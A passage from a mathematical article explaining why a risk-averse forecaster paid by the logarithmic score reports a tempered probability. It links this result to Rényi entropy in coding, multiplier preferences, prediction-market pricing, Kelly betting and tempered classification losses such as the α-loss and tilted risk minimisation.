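in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. As α tends to one it tends to the Shannon entropy, and as α tends to zero it tends to the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. The lengths that attain the bound are

l(x) = −log₂ [p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α],

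which are the ordinary ideal lengths for the tempered distribution. *Guessing under source uncertainty* gives the theorem for every γ above −1 except zero, the range in which the power law holds for forecasters.

These lengths are rarely whole numbers. Rounding each one up adds less than one bit, and Campbell made this addition negligible by coding long blocks of symbols together. For single symbols, Bercher (2011), in *Source Coding with Escort Distributions and Rényi Entropy Bounds*, suggests giving a standard coding algorithm the tempered distribution instead of the true one. He does this with Huffman's algorithm for a source of seven symbols. The table gives his codeword lengths, the average length, and the cost at γ = 1.5, where the matching exponent is 0.4.

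| Probability of symbol | α = 1 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Average length | 1.95 | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Cost at γ = 1.5 | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.39 |

Campbell's bound for this source is 2.37 bits, so the last code is nearly optimal. It lengthens the most common codeword from one bit to two to shorten the rarest from six bits to four.

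A designer can have practical reasons, apart from risk aversion, to penalize long codewords exponentially. Somazzi, Ferragina and Garlaschelli (2023), in *On nonlinear compression costs*, mention DNA storage, where encoding and decoding equipment is very expensive, and buffers that overflow if too many bits arrive. For positive γ, the probability that a codeword's length l reaches T is at most E[2^(γ l)]/2^(γT), so lowering the exponential cost also lowers this bound on the risk of overflow. A negative γ is useful when a receiver has one brief chance to catch a whole message and only short codewords will get through.

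Somazzi and colleagues also tested which exponent minimises the cost. They coded strings of 50 independent symbols from a three-letter alphabet, with an exponential cost corresponding to γ = 0.8. The cost was lowest near α = 1/1.8 ≈ 0.556, the value given by Campbell's theorem, where it exceeded the bound by about two bits over the whole string. On a sample of Wikipedia text, where neighbouring symbols are far from independent, tempering still reduced the exponential cost relative to a standard coder.

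### What each report is worth

Campbell's bound is the best value a forecaster can reach, and there is an exact formula for how far any other report falls short of it. Write q* for the tempered belief and Z for the sum Σ p(x)^α. Then p(x) = [Z q*(x)]^(1+γ), and so

Σ p(x) q(x)^(−γ) = Z^(1+γ) Σ q*(x)^(1+γ) q(x)^(−γ).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by −1/γ turns the left-hand side into the certainty equivalent of the report q. The result is

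CE(q) = −H_α(p) − D_(1/α)(q*‖q).

The last term is a Rényi divergence, which for an order β other than one is

D_β(r‖q) = (1/(β−1)) log Σ r(x)^β q(x)^(1−β).

Here β is 1/α, or 1+γ. For any positive order, this divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best report is therefore q*, and its value is −H_α(p). This proves the power law again for every γ above −1 except zero, without using the Lagrangian or checking second derivatives. As γ tends to zero, q* tends to p and the formula becomes the risk-neutral forecaster's decomposition into Shannon entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence.

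In the weather example at γ = 1, reporting two thirds instead of 0.8 raised the certainty equivalent from −0.693 to −0.588. The gap of 0.105 is the Rényi divergence of order 2 from the tempered report to the honest one, as the formula requires:

log [(2/3)²/0.8 + (1/3)²/0.2] = log(10/9) = 0.105.

An employer who cares only about average scores sees just the loss of 0.044. The forecaster accepts this loss because her discount for risk, the amount by which her certainty equivalent lies below her average score, falls from 0.193 to 0.044. In general, the discount at the best report is the loss of average score divided by γ, so the two are equal here only because γ = 1.

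At γ = 1, the weather forecaster is indifferent between an honest report and a uniform one, whatever the belief. If n outcomes are possible, each contributes p(x)/p(x) = 1 to the expectation of 1/q under an honest report. The expectation is therefore n, and both reports are worth −log n. Above γ = 1, the honest report is worth less than the uniform one, unless the belief is itself uniform. With γ = 2 and a belief of 0.8, the forecaster values the honest report at −0.916 and the uniform one at −0.693. In coding terms, the codeword lengths that minimize average length can be penalized more heavily than equal lengths for every symbol.

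The same divergence measures the harm from a mistaken belief. Suppose a forecaster believes p′ when the true frequencies are p, and tempers p′ with the usual exponent. Her loss, judged by the certainty equivalent under p, is the Rényi divergence of order 1/α from the tempered p to the tempered p′. Bracher, Lapidoth and Pfister (2017) use this relation in *Distributed Task Encoding* to study sorting tasks with a limited number of labels. *Guessing under source uncertainty* gives the corresponding penalty for a code designed for the wrong source, which is accurate to within one bit when codeword lengths are whole numbers.

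### An honest report of a pessimistic belief

Now suppose that a forecaster is risk-neutral about her score but does not fully trust her belief p. She imagines an opponent who, once she has chosen her report, replaces p with some other distribution r so as to lower her expected score. The opponent pays a penalty for moving r away from p. With D, without a subscript, for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, she values the report q at

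min over r of { E_r[log q] + D(r‖p)/γ }, for γ > 0.

This is the certainty equivalent of the risk-averse forecaster. To see why, let w be the distribution proportional to p(x) q(x)^(−γ). Writing out D(r‖w) and rearranging gives, for every r,

E_r[log q] + D(r‖p)/γ = CE(q) + D(r‖w)/γ.

The last term is never negative and is zero only at r = w, so the opponent's best choice is w and the minimum is CE(q). Kumar and colleagues derive Campbell's bound from a version of this formula, which probabilists associate with Donsker and Varadhan.

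The worst-case belief w gives extra weight to outcomes for which the report has a low probability. If γ = 1 and the forecaster honestly reports her belief of 0.8, the weights are 0.8/0.8 and 0.2/0.2, so the opponent chooses even odds. Her expected score under even odds is −0.916 and the penalty adds 0.223, for a total of −0.693. If she reports two thirds instead, the weights are 1.2 and 0.6, so w is also two thirds, which is closer to her belief. Her expected score is −0.637 and the penalty adds 0.049, for a total of −0.588.

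In the second case the report and the worst-case belief w are the same. This is always true at the best report, because w is then the reweighted belief that Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller proved equal to the report. Her best report is therefore honest about a pessimistic belief, where "pessimistic" means unfavourable to her score, not necessarily that she expects bad weather.

This game also explains the earlier formula of Chambers and colleagues, in which the report minimises V(q) + D(q‖p)/γ. If the opponent moves first and chooses r, the forecaster's best reply is to report r, which earns her V(r) on average. The opponent therefore picks the r that minimises V(r) + D(r‖p)/γ. The order of moves does not change the outcome. Chambers and colleagues caution that an optimal report may not exist when a score can be infinite, as the logarithmic score can, but the power law gives one here for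 every belief.

For negative γ the last term in the identity, D(r‖w)/γ, is never positive, so w now gives a maximum. A mildly risk-seeking forecaster values her report under the most favourable belief, with a charge for moving far from p. At γ = −0.5 and a belief of 0.8, her report of 0.941 is an honest statement of an optimistic belief. There is no longer an opponent. She in effect chooses the belief and the report together, and each reinforces the other. With both set to r, the objective is

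(1 + 1/γ) Σ r log r − (1/γ) Σ r log p.

When γ is between −1 and 0, the coefficient of Σ r log r is negative, which keeps the best r away from certainty. At γ = −1 the coefficient is zero, and her report assigns probability 1 to a single outcome.

### Risk aversion or doubt about the model

Economists call the worst-case criterion multiplier preferences, which Hansen and Sargent introduced in 2001 for people making decisions with a model they suspect is wrong. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes a decision maker who has a best guess at the probabilities but doesn't fully trust it. She gives less consideration to alternatives the further they are from that guess. The parameter θ, which multiplies the divergence from the guess, measures her trust in it. For the forecaster, θ is 1/γ. *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets*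 (2026) uses the same correspondence for households that save against uncertain income.

A forecaster who reports two thirds may therefore trust her 0.8 but dislike variation in her score, or she may be indifferent to variation but distrust her 0.8. More reports of the same kind can't distinguish these two forecasters, because both value every report identically. Changing the stakes can't either, because multiplying the score by b replaces γ with γb for both.

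Strzalecki shows that bets on events with known probabilities would separate them. In his example, Ellsberg's paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people are indifferent between the colours in either urn, yet prefer to bet on the first urn. Someone with multiplier preferences does the same, because she has no doubt about the first urn's probabilities. An ordinary risk-averse person who thinks the colours equally likely in both urns has no reason to prefer either. Strzalecki proposes measuring a person's risk aversion from what she would pay for a bet on the known urn, and then θ from how much less she would pay for a bet on the unknown one. In forecasting, the doubtful forecaster would report 0.8 for a red draw from an urn she knows is 80 per cent red, while the risk-averse one would still report two thirds.

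Only a particular form of doubt produces a tempered report. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) points out that multiplier preferences treat all errors in the model symmetrically and penalise them only by their divergence. They therefore don't describe a forecaster who suspects only that her instruments overstate the chance of rain. The paper proposes a variant that excludes some alternatives from the start.

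Hansen and Sargent also studied constraint preferences, under which the opponent may choose, without penalty, any r whose divergence from p is at most a fixed amount. The best report is still a tempered belief, but the exponent now varies with the belief. With a limit of 0.049, a forecaster who believes 0.8 reports two thirds, as before. One who believes 0.99 reports 0.946, an exponent of about 0.62. Under the penalty with γ = 1, she would have reported 0.909.

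A forecaster's doubt can also have two layers. Suppose she gives equal weight to two weather models, one that puts the probability of wet at 0.9 and another that puts it at 0.7. She may doubt the weights, the models, or both. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) proves that the two layers reduce to a single exponential criterion exactly when one parameter governs both. The baseline is then the average prediction, here 0.8, and at γ = 1 she reports two thirds. If she trusts both models and doubts only the weights, again with a parameter of 1, her best report is about 0.787.

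Macroeconomists have argued over the two readings because the choice affects what a policy is worth. QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* recounts that Tallarini could match the returns on shares and safe bonds only by giving consumers a risk-aversion coefficient of around 50 or 75, depending on the model of consumption growth. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found such values in people's insurance or investment choices. *Doubts or Variability?* (Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, 2009) reinterprets the coefficient as doubt about the model of growth. On their reading, asset prices give information about the benefit of removing that doubt rather than the benefit of smoothing booms and recessions.

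They also judge the size of the coefficient differently. They ask how often a statistical test would confuse the trusted model with its worst-case alternative, rather than what gambles a person would refuse. QuantEcon calculates that, with 235 quarters of data and consumption that follows a random walk, a coefficient of about 44 corresponds to an error rate of 5 per cent. The same check works for the weather forecaster. After 20 days of the kind to which she gives 0.8, a test that picks whichever of 0.8 and two thirds fits better will be wrong about a quarter of the time, so her doubt is reasonable. After 100 such days the error rate is about 6 per cent, and that much doubt is harder to defend. A long record gives her no comparable reason to become less risk-averse.

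The remedy for a tempered report depends on its cause. If the forecaster is risk-averse, her employer can fix the problem by changing how he pays her. If she doubts her model, he would do better to give her more data. Some experimenters pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that aversion to monetary risk no longer matters. Chambers and colleagues stress that such mechanisms are not designed to address aversion to unknown probabilities, so a forecaster who doubts her model may still shade her reports.

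A cautious reader should not adopt the report of two thirds, even if doubt is the cause, because it reflects the worst case for the forecaster's score and the reader has other things at stake. Suppose a farmer loses one unit of utility if it rains, shares the forecaster's best guess of 0.8, and doubts it to the same degree, with γ = 1. His worst-case probability of rain is 0.916, so the report of two thirds departs from 0.8 in the wrong direction for him. He needs her best guess of 0.8 so that he can apply his own caution to it.

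## Rewards relative to a baseline forecast, and rewards summed over questions

So far the forecaster's reward has depended only on her own report. An employer who already has a forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain, may prefer to pay her only for improving on it. Let r(x) be the probability that this baseline forecast gives to outcome x. Her reward is then

log q(x) − log r(x),

which is zero in every outcome if she repeats the baseline.

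Nau, Jose and Winkler (2007), in *Scoring Rules, Entropy, and Imprecise Probabilities*, argue for rewards relative to a baseline forecast. They point out that the usual scoring rules in effect reward a forecaster for differing from the uniform distribution, which is seldom the right reference point. Weather forecasters try to improve on historical records, and sports forecasters try to improve on public betting odds.

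### The baseline formula

A risk-neutral forecaster can ignore the baseline, because her report does not affect log r(x) and subtracting it changes the expected reward of every report by the same amount. A forecaster with exponential utility cannot ignore it, because −log r(x) differs between outcomes and so affects which outcomes leave her worst off. Adding the same constant in every outcome would not change her report.

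If outcome i occurs, her utility is [1 − (q_i/r_i)^(−γ)]/γ. Equating the derivatives across outcomes, as in the original derivation, gives p_i r_i^γ q_i^(−(1+γ)) = λ. Her best report, again for any γ above −1, is therefore

q_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+γ)) × r_i^(γ/(1+γ)).

The belief has exponent α and the baseline has exponent 1 − α. For a yes-or-no event, the log-odds of the report are a weighted average of the log-odds of the belief and of the baseline, with weight α on the belief. If the baseline is uniform, r_i is the same for every outcome and cancels, which leaves the usual power law. Risk aversion therefore moves the report towards the baseline, and towards the uniform distribution only when that is the baseline.

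Suppose the weather forecaster believes the probability of a wet day is 0.8, the baseline is 0.95, and γ = 1. The corresponding odds are 4 and 19, with geometric mean 8.72, so she reports 0.897, which is more extreme than her belief.

| Report for wet | Reward if wet | Reward if dry | Average reward | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | −0.172 | 1.386 | 0.140 | 0 |
| 0.897 | −0.057 | 0.722 | 0.099 | 0.057 |
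| 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An honest report would be a bet on a dry day, at odds she finds very attractive. But she dislikes the risk, so she makes a smaller bet by staying closer to the baseline. A reader who knew that γ was 1 but forgot the baseline would try to undo her caution by doubling the log-odds of her report. He would get 0.987, which is further from her belief than her report is.

A mildly risk-seeking forecaster shifts her report away from the baseline, because 1 − α is then negative. With the same belief and baseline and γ = −0.5, she reports a probability of 0.457 for rain, even though she thinks rain is much more likely than not.

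With three or more outcomes, her report may differ from the baseline even on an outcome where her belief matches it. If her beliefs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the baseline is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, then at γ = 1 she reports 0.380 for the middle outcome. She disagrees with the baseline about the other two outcomes, which makes both risky, so she shifts probability to the middle one.

A suitable baseline also keeps the report from depending on how a question groups its outcomes. Dividing "dry" into four equally likely kinds of dry day lowered the report for wet from two thirds to one half. If the baseline gives 0.5 to wet and 0.125 to each kind of dry day, the report for wet returns to two thirds. This is because the belief and the baseline divide "dry" in the same proportions, so the four parts together contribute as much as the undivided outcome did.

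### Prediction markets

In a market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson introduced in 2003, forecasters take turns replacing the current probabilities with their own, and each forecaster's baseline is the previous report. In the logarithmic version, each receives b log(q/r), where q is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs and r is the probability she replaced. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes each trader as in effect responsible for paying the previous trader's score. The sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the final and opening forecasts, so in a yes-or-no market that opens at even odds, the sponsor can lose at most b log 2.

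Participants usually trade shares instead of announcing probabilities. A Yes share pays £1 if the event happens, and an automated market maker moves the price after every trade. Suppose b is £100 and the price of Yes is 0.95. A trader has a belief of 0.8 and a risk aversion of 0.01 per pound, so γ = 1. She sells about 78 shares for £72.18, which lowers the price to 0.897. If the event happens, she owes £77.91, for a net loss of £5.73. Otherwise she keeps the £72.18. Her loss and gain are a hundred times the rewards in the table.

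A risk-neutral trader would have kept selling until the price reached 0.8. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which reports an experiment that gives each trader £1000 in such a market, calls this price myopically optimal because it assumes the trader considers only her payoff from the current round.

Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014) show in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* that a trader with exponential utility moves the market's vector of outstanding shares to a weighted average of its current value and the value that matches her belief. Her belief has weight 1/(1+γ) and the current value has weight γ/(1+γ). With finitely many outcomes, the shares correspond to log probabilities, so this is the baseline formula.

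The result also covers continuous quantities. Suppose the market's forecast of tomorrow's temperature is a normal distribution with mean 14 and variance 4, and the trader believes in a mean of 20 and a variance of 1. At γ = 1, she moves the market's forecast to a mean of 18.8 and a variance of 1.6. The new mean is closer to hers than to the market's because her belief has the smaller variance.

A sponsor who raises b attracts trade with larger rewards, but γ rises in proportion. The trader in the example would move the price to 0.822 if b were £10, and only to 0.943 if it were £1000. Karimi and Dimitrov discuss this trade-off for markets inside companies, which often have few traders. A small b keeps prices near each trader's belief, but it also lets modest trades move prices a long way.

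### What the market price averages

Risk aversion has an advantage for the sponsor. When traders are risk-neutral and hold to their beliefs, each resets the price to her own belief, so the price retains nothing from earlier traders. A risk-averse trader moves the price only part of the way to her belief, so it still partly reflects what earlier traders believed.

In *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents*, Chakraborty and Das study trades on yes-or-no events. They prove that for any risk-averse utility and any market scoring rule that meets some smoothness conditions, the new price lies strictly between the old price and the trader's belief, and increases with both. The price is therefore an opinion pool, a formula that combines several probabilities into one, in this case the opening forecast and the beliefs of everyone who has traded.

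The form of the pool depends on the trader's utility. In their supplementary proofs, Chakraborty and Das show that under the logarithmic rule the price is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, if and only if the trader has exponential utility. For the price to be a weighted arithmetic mean, her utility for a gain c must be log(e^((c+B)/b) − 1), where B is the most she can lose. They call this utility atypical, and it is hard to see why anyone would have it, since it contains the sponsor's parameter b.

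Suppose three traders with γ = 1 and beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 arrive in that order at a market that opens at 0.5. The last belief has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and the first belief and the opening price 1/8 each. The final price is 0.798, but it would be 0.744 if the traders arrived in reverse order. A sponsor who reads the price as a consensus is therefore giving extra weight to whoever came last.

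The order ceases to matter if traders can return. Abernethy and colleagues show that a trader who already holds shares behaves like someone with no shares and a different belief. The trader who sold at 0.95 and stopped at 0.897 now acts as if she believed 0.897, so she has no reason to trade again until someone else moves the price. In equilibrium, the log-odds of the price are

(L₀ + Σ L_k/γ_k) / (1 + Σ 1/γ_k),

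where L₀ is the log-odds of the opening price, and L_k and γ_k are the log-odds of trader k's belief and her risk parameter. The three traders reach 0.731 in any order. More risk-averse traders count for less, although the paper's introduction describes the weights as proportional to risk aversion.

The opening price enters this formula like the belief of one more trader with γ = 1. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) explains why by showing that the logarithmic market maker is equivalent to one with exponential utility. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) also finds that repeated trading leads to a geometric mean of the beliefs of the traders and the market maker. The paper warns that this result fails for risk-neutral traders, with whom the price may never settle. Two such traders with fixed beliefs of 0.6 and 0.9 would move the price back and forth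 for as long as the market stayed open.

### Betting and the Kelly criterion

A gambler who divides all her money among the horses in a race faces the same problem. Suppose she stakes a fraction q_i on horse i, and the bookmaker pays back 1/r_i for each pound staked on horse i if it wins, where the r_i sum to one. If horse i wins, her wealth is multiplied by q_i/r_i, so its logarithm changes by log q_i − log r_i, which is the reward relative to a baseline.

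Now suppose she has a power utility for money, so she maximises the expectation of −S^(−γ)/γ, where S is the factor by which her wealth grows. Since S^(−γ) = e^(−γ log S), a power utility of wealth is an exponential utility of log wealth. Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019), in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*, derive the optimal stakes for this gambler, which match the baseline formula when γ replaces the paper's −β.

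At γ = 0 the gambler maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, which is Kelly's criterion. She stakes a fraction p_i of her wealth on each horse i, whatever the odds. Kelly showed that if the same race is repeated many times, the growth rate of her wealth tends to the expected logarithm of S. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) writes that rate as D(p‖r) − D(p‖q), so she profits to the extent that her stakes are closer to the true probabilities than the bookmaker's odds are. If the true probability is 0.8 and the odds imply 0.95, a Kelly gambler's money grows by about 15 per cent a race in the long run. A gambler with γ = 1 sees growth of about 10 per cent, but loses only 6 per cent when the favourite wins, compared with 16 per cent for the Kelly gambler.

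Economists measure attitudes to proportional gains and losses by relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone who cares only about expected wealth. For this gambler it is 1 + γ, the temperature T. A Kelly gambler has γ = 0 and therefore a relative risk aversion of 1, so she is neutral about risk in log wealth but averse to risk in money. When γ is between −1 and 0, relative risk aversion is still positive, and the gambler still spreads her stakes. At γ = −1 it is zero, so she cares only about her expected return and bets everything on the horse with the largest p_i/r_i. This is why a risk-seeking forecaster reports a probability of 1 for a single outcome when γ reaches −1.

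Real bookmakers keep a margin, so a gambler's stakes no longer reveal her full set of probabilities. Bleuler and colleagues show that when the odds are unfair, a gambler with γ above −1 holds some money back and bets only on horses whose expected return exceeds a threshold. Suppose a bookmaker returns £1 per pound staked on the favourite and £19 on the outsider. A gambler with γ = 1 who gives the favourite a 0.8 probability of winning keeps 94.4 per cent of her money and stakes the rest on the outsider, even though she expects the favourite to win.

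Nau and colleagues work with a broader family of utilities and connect these bets to scoring rules. Their gambler bets at fair odds against an opponent whose probabilities are r. They prove that the utility she gets in each outcome, when she bets as well as she can, is itself a proper score of her belief. It belongs to a family called the weighted pseudospherical scores. For the power utilities, the family's parameter is the exponent α, so that 1 gives the logarithmic score, 2 goes with square-root utility and 1/2 with reciprocal utility, the case γ = 1. There the score for outcome i is

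2 [1 − √(r_i/p_i) × Σ √(p_j r_j)].

With an even baseline and a stated belief of 0.8, this rule gives 0.5 on a wet day and −1 on a dry one. These rewards are twice the utilities the risk-averse forecaster gets by reporting two thirds under the logarithmic rule with the same baseline. She can state 0.8 here because the tempering is already built into the rule. But this holds only if the rewards are in units of utility. If they were in money, she would apply her risk aversion to them and temper her report again.

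### Many questions

Forecasters usually answer more than one question. One might expect the risks to average out over a long series, so that even a cautious forecaster could afford to be honest. With exponential utility and a summed score, they do not. The total score is Σ log q_k, where q_k is now the probability she gave to what happened on question k, and its exponential is a product:

e^(−γ Σ log q_k) = Π q_k^(−γ).

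If she believes the questions are independent, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations, so her certainty equivalent for the whole series is the sum of those for the separate questions. She does best by maximising each one, so she uses the same exponent on every question. Learning some results along the way doesn't change this, since a score she has already earned is a constant.

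Over 100 days with a belief of 0.8, the total score from honest reports has a mean of −50 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. That spread is small relative to the total, but the mean and variance are both 100 times their one-day values, and exponential utility trades one off against the other at a fixed rate. The forecaster values the honest reports at −69.3 and the tempered ones at −58.8.

Paying the average score instead of the total has a large effect because it divides every score, and therefore γ, by n. A forecaster with γ = 1 and a belief of 0.8 reports 0.779 when her pay is the average over 10 questions and 0.798 when it is the average over 100. Her reports become more honest only because less is at stake on each question. Paying for one question drawn at random costs the employer the same on average, but it leaves her exponent at 1/(1+γ) because the drawn question counts in full.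 Exponential objectives over a training set involve the same choice between a total, an average and a single example.

When two questions concern the same event, adding their scores doubles the reward, which has the same effect as doubling γ. With a belief of 0.8 and γ = 1, the exponent drops from 1/2 to 1/3 and the report from 0.667 to 0.614. If a tournament repeated a question about next Saturday's weather every day for a week and added the seven scores, the same forecaster would report 0.543 each day, provided her belief never changed. Averaging the scores would restore her report to 0.667.

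### Hedging across related questions

Most related questions are neither independent nor identical. A forecaster then treats her score on one question as an exposure when she answers another. Suppose she will receive an outside amount h_i, in units of score, if outcome i occurs. Her utility is multiplied by e^(−γh_i), so she reports as if her belief were proportional to p_i e^(−γh_i). The shares in Abernethy and colleagues' market rest on this principle, and a baseline is the special case h_i = −log r_i. A forecaster with γ = 1 who will lose one unit if it rains reports 0.767 instead of 0.667, because the higher report earns her more if it rains and so offsets part of the loss.

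Suppose she thinks rain has probability 0.8 in each of two neighbouring towns. She thinks both will be wet with probability 0.75, both dry with probability 0.15, only the first wet with probability 0.05, and only the second wet with probability 0.05. If the employer adds the scores and γ = 1, her best report is 0.625 for each town. This is between 0.667, her best report for independent questions, and 0.614, her best report when the same question is scored twice. A dry day in one town probably means a low score in the other, so she lowers both reports further than she would for independent questions to limit the combined loss.

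The risks on different questions can also partly offset each other. Suppose she gives each of two teams a 0.2 chance of winning a tournament that only one team can win. Because at most one of her two answers can score badly, she reports 0.303 for each team, which is closer to her belief than the 0.333 she would report if the questions were independent.

Hedging can distort even a belief of one half, which risk aversion would not change if the question were scored alone under the plain logarithmic score. Suppose the second question is whether a river will rise above a certain mark. She gives this an even chance, but thinks it can happen only on a wet day. At γ = 1 she reports 0.454 for the river and 0.680 for rain. The river is more likely to stay low on a dry day, when her rain score is poor, so she lowers her river report to score better if it does. An analyst who looked only at her river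 forecasts would see a bias towards low water and might suspect her model of the river, although the cause is her reward for the rain question. Paying her for only one question, drawn at random, removes this kind of hedge because she never receives two scores together.

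## Training objectives whose optimum is a tempered distribution

Like the forecaster, a machine-learning classifier reports probabilities. For each input, such as a photograph, it gives a probability to each possible label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier to lower its average loss on labelled examples. If the loss is −log q, where q is the probability given to the recorded label, a classifier with the lowest possible average loss reports the true frequencies p of the labels for each input. Several other losses are exponential utilities of log q with the sign reversed. A classifier that minimises one of these reports a tempered version of p. Choosing such a loss therefore also sets a value of γ, which the engineer may not realise.

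### The α-loss

For a positive α other than 1, the α-loss is

(α/(α−1)) × (1 − q^(1−1/α)).

Set γ = 1/α − 1. Then 1 − 1/α is −γ and α/(α−1) is −1/γ, so the loss equals

−(1 − q^(−γ))/γ,

which is the exponential utility of log q with its sign reversed. Solving for α gives α = 1/(1+γ), so the α in the loss's name is the exponent in the best report.

Liao and colleagues introduced the loss for α of at least 1, to describe an adversary who tries to guess private information. Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, extended it to all positive α, including infinity. They prove that the true label distribution, raised to the power α and renormalised, uniquely minimises the expected loss. At α = ∞, the minimiser is unique only if one label is more likely than every other. They write the minimum loss in terms of Arimoto's conditional entropy, which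 for a single input is the Rényi entropy in Campbell's bound.

| α | γ | Loss | Usual name | Report when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/q − 1 | exponential loss | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0 | −log q | log loss | 0.800 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 − 2√q | none | 0.941 |
| ∞ | −1 | 1 − q | soft 0–1 loss | 1 |

AdaBoost, an algorithm that adds many simple classifiers together to produce a score z whose sign gives the predicted label, minimises the exponential loss. If z is the reported log-odds of the positive label, the reported probability of that label is 1/(1+e^(−z)), and 1/q − 1 becomes e^(−z) for a positive example and e^z for a negative one. Since α is 1/2, the best z is half the true log-odds, so the score should be doubled before it is converted to a probability. For two-label problems, Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification* that the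 best score is α times the log-odds for every α of at least 1, and the same algebra works below 1.

At the other end of the table, the 0–1 loss counts mistakes, and its soft version is the probability that a label drawn at random from the reported distribution is wrong. The choice of α also affects how hard training is. For logistic regression, the expected loss is convex in the parameters when α is at most 1. Above 1, it stays convex only if the parameters are confined to a small enough region.

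Sypherd and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, three standard sets of small images, after flipping some labels or making some classes rare. Values of α above 1 made their networks more robust to flipped labels, and values below 1 made them more sensitive to rare classes. For most applications they recommend an α between 0.8 and 8 (γ between 0.25 and −0.875). In their two-label paper, α = 2 beat the log loss for logistic regression on MNIST.

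The tempered optimum doesn't explain either benefit. Raising probabilities to a positive power preserves their order, so an unrestricted classifier trained on unlimited data picks the same label for every α. If a rare class has a true probability of 5 per cent for some input, α = 1/2 raises the reported probability to 18.7 per cent, but the common class is still more likely. Random label flips don't change the most likely label unless they are very frequent, so training with the log loss would also recover it under the same conditions. The gains in accuracy must come from limited data, limited classifiers or the course of training.

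### Corrupted labels

Generalised cross-entropy is the loss (1 − q^k)/k with k between 0 and 1. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed it in 2018 for mislabelled data. It is the risk-seeking half of the α-loss, with γ = −k and α = 1/(1−k). *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places it in a wider family of losses that limit the penalty for a confident mistake by replacing the logarithm with a power.

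The limit matters because wrongly labelled examples tend to be the ones whose labels a partly trained classifier gives a low probability. Each example's gradient is its log-loss gradient multiplied by q^k. If a network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.01, setting k = 0.5 reduces that example's gradient to a tenth of its log-loss value. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, compared this loss with ordinary training and with their own tilted loss on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly.

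| Training method | 20% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | 80% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.5 | 71.9 | 28.4 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 80.5 | 75.0 | 43.3 |
| Tilted loss | 79.5 | 76.8 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary training, wrongly labelled images removed | 82.8 | 82.0 | 79.2 |

With 20 per cent label noise, the two robust losses recover between a third and three fifths of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. With 80 per cent noise, they recover about a third at best. Li and colleagues tested random noise and left adversarial corruption to future work.

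These results concern accuracy, but an engineer may also want the probabilities that clean labels would have produced. In *Being Properly Improper*, Sypherd, Nock and Sankar (2021) observe that a proper loss is unsuitable for this because it trains the classifier to report the corrupted frequencies. An improper loss distorts its optimum, and the right distortion can cancel the corruption. For two labels, the α that cancels it is the log-odds of the clean probability divided by the log-odds of the corrupted one. If random flips affect fewer than half the labels, they push every probability towards one half, so this ratio is at least 1.

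The table shows what happens when one label in five is flipped.

| Clean probability | Frequency after flips | α that restores it | Report at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.560 | 1.68 | 0.618 |
| 0.80 | 0.680 | 1.84 | 0.819 |
| 0.95 | 0.770 | 2.44 | 0.918 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 3.41 | 0.937 |

No single α recovers the true probability in every row. At α = 2 the classifier is slightly overconfident about doubtful cases and underconfident about clear ones. The paper acknowledges that an exact correction needs a different α for each input, and that choosing it would take knowledge engineers seldom have. It proves that some fixed α above 1 does better than the log loss for this kind of noise, but the proof doesn't identify which one. An engineer who knows that the flip rate is 0.2 doesn't need α, because he can subtract 0.2 from the reported frequency and divide by 0.6, which turns 0.68 back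 into exactly 0.8.

Sypherd, Nock and Sankar also prove that the focal loss, another popular variant of the log loss that multiplies −log q by a power of 1 − q, cannot cancel every distortion. The α-loss can do so only after they extend it to negative α, which swaps the two labels and so handles data in which more than half the labels are flipped.

### Tilted risk minimisation

Generalised cross-entropy changes each example's loss before averaging. Tilted empirical risk minimisation leaves the individual losses f_i alone and changes the average, minimising

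(1/t) log [ (1/N) Σ e^(t f_i) ]

over N examples. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, apply it to many kinds of loss. With the log loss, e^(t f) is q^(−t), so the objective is the entropic objective with its sign reversed, and t is γ.

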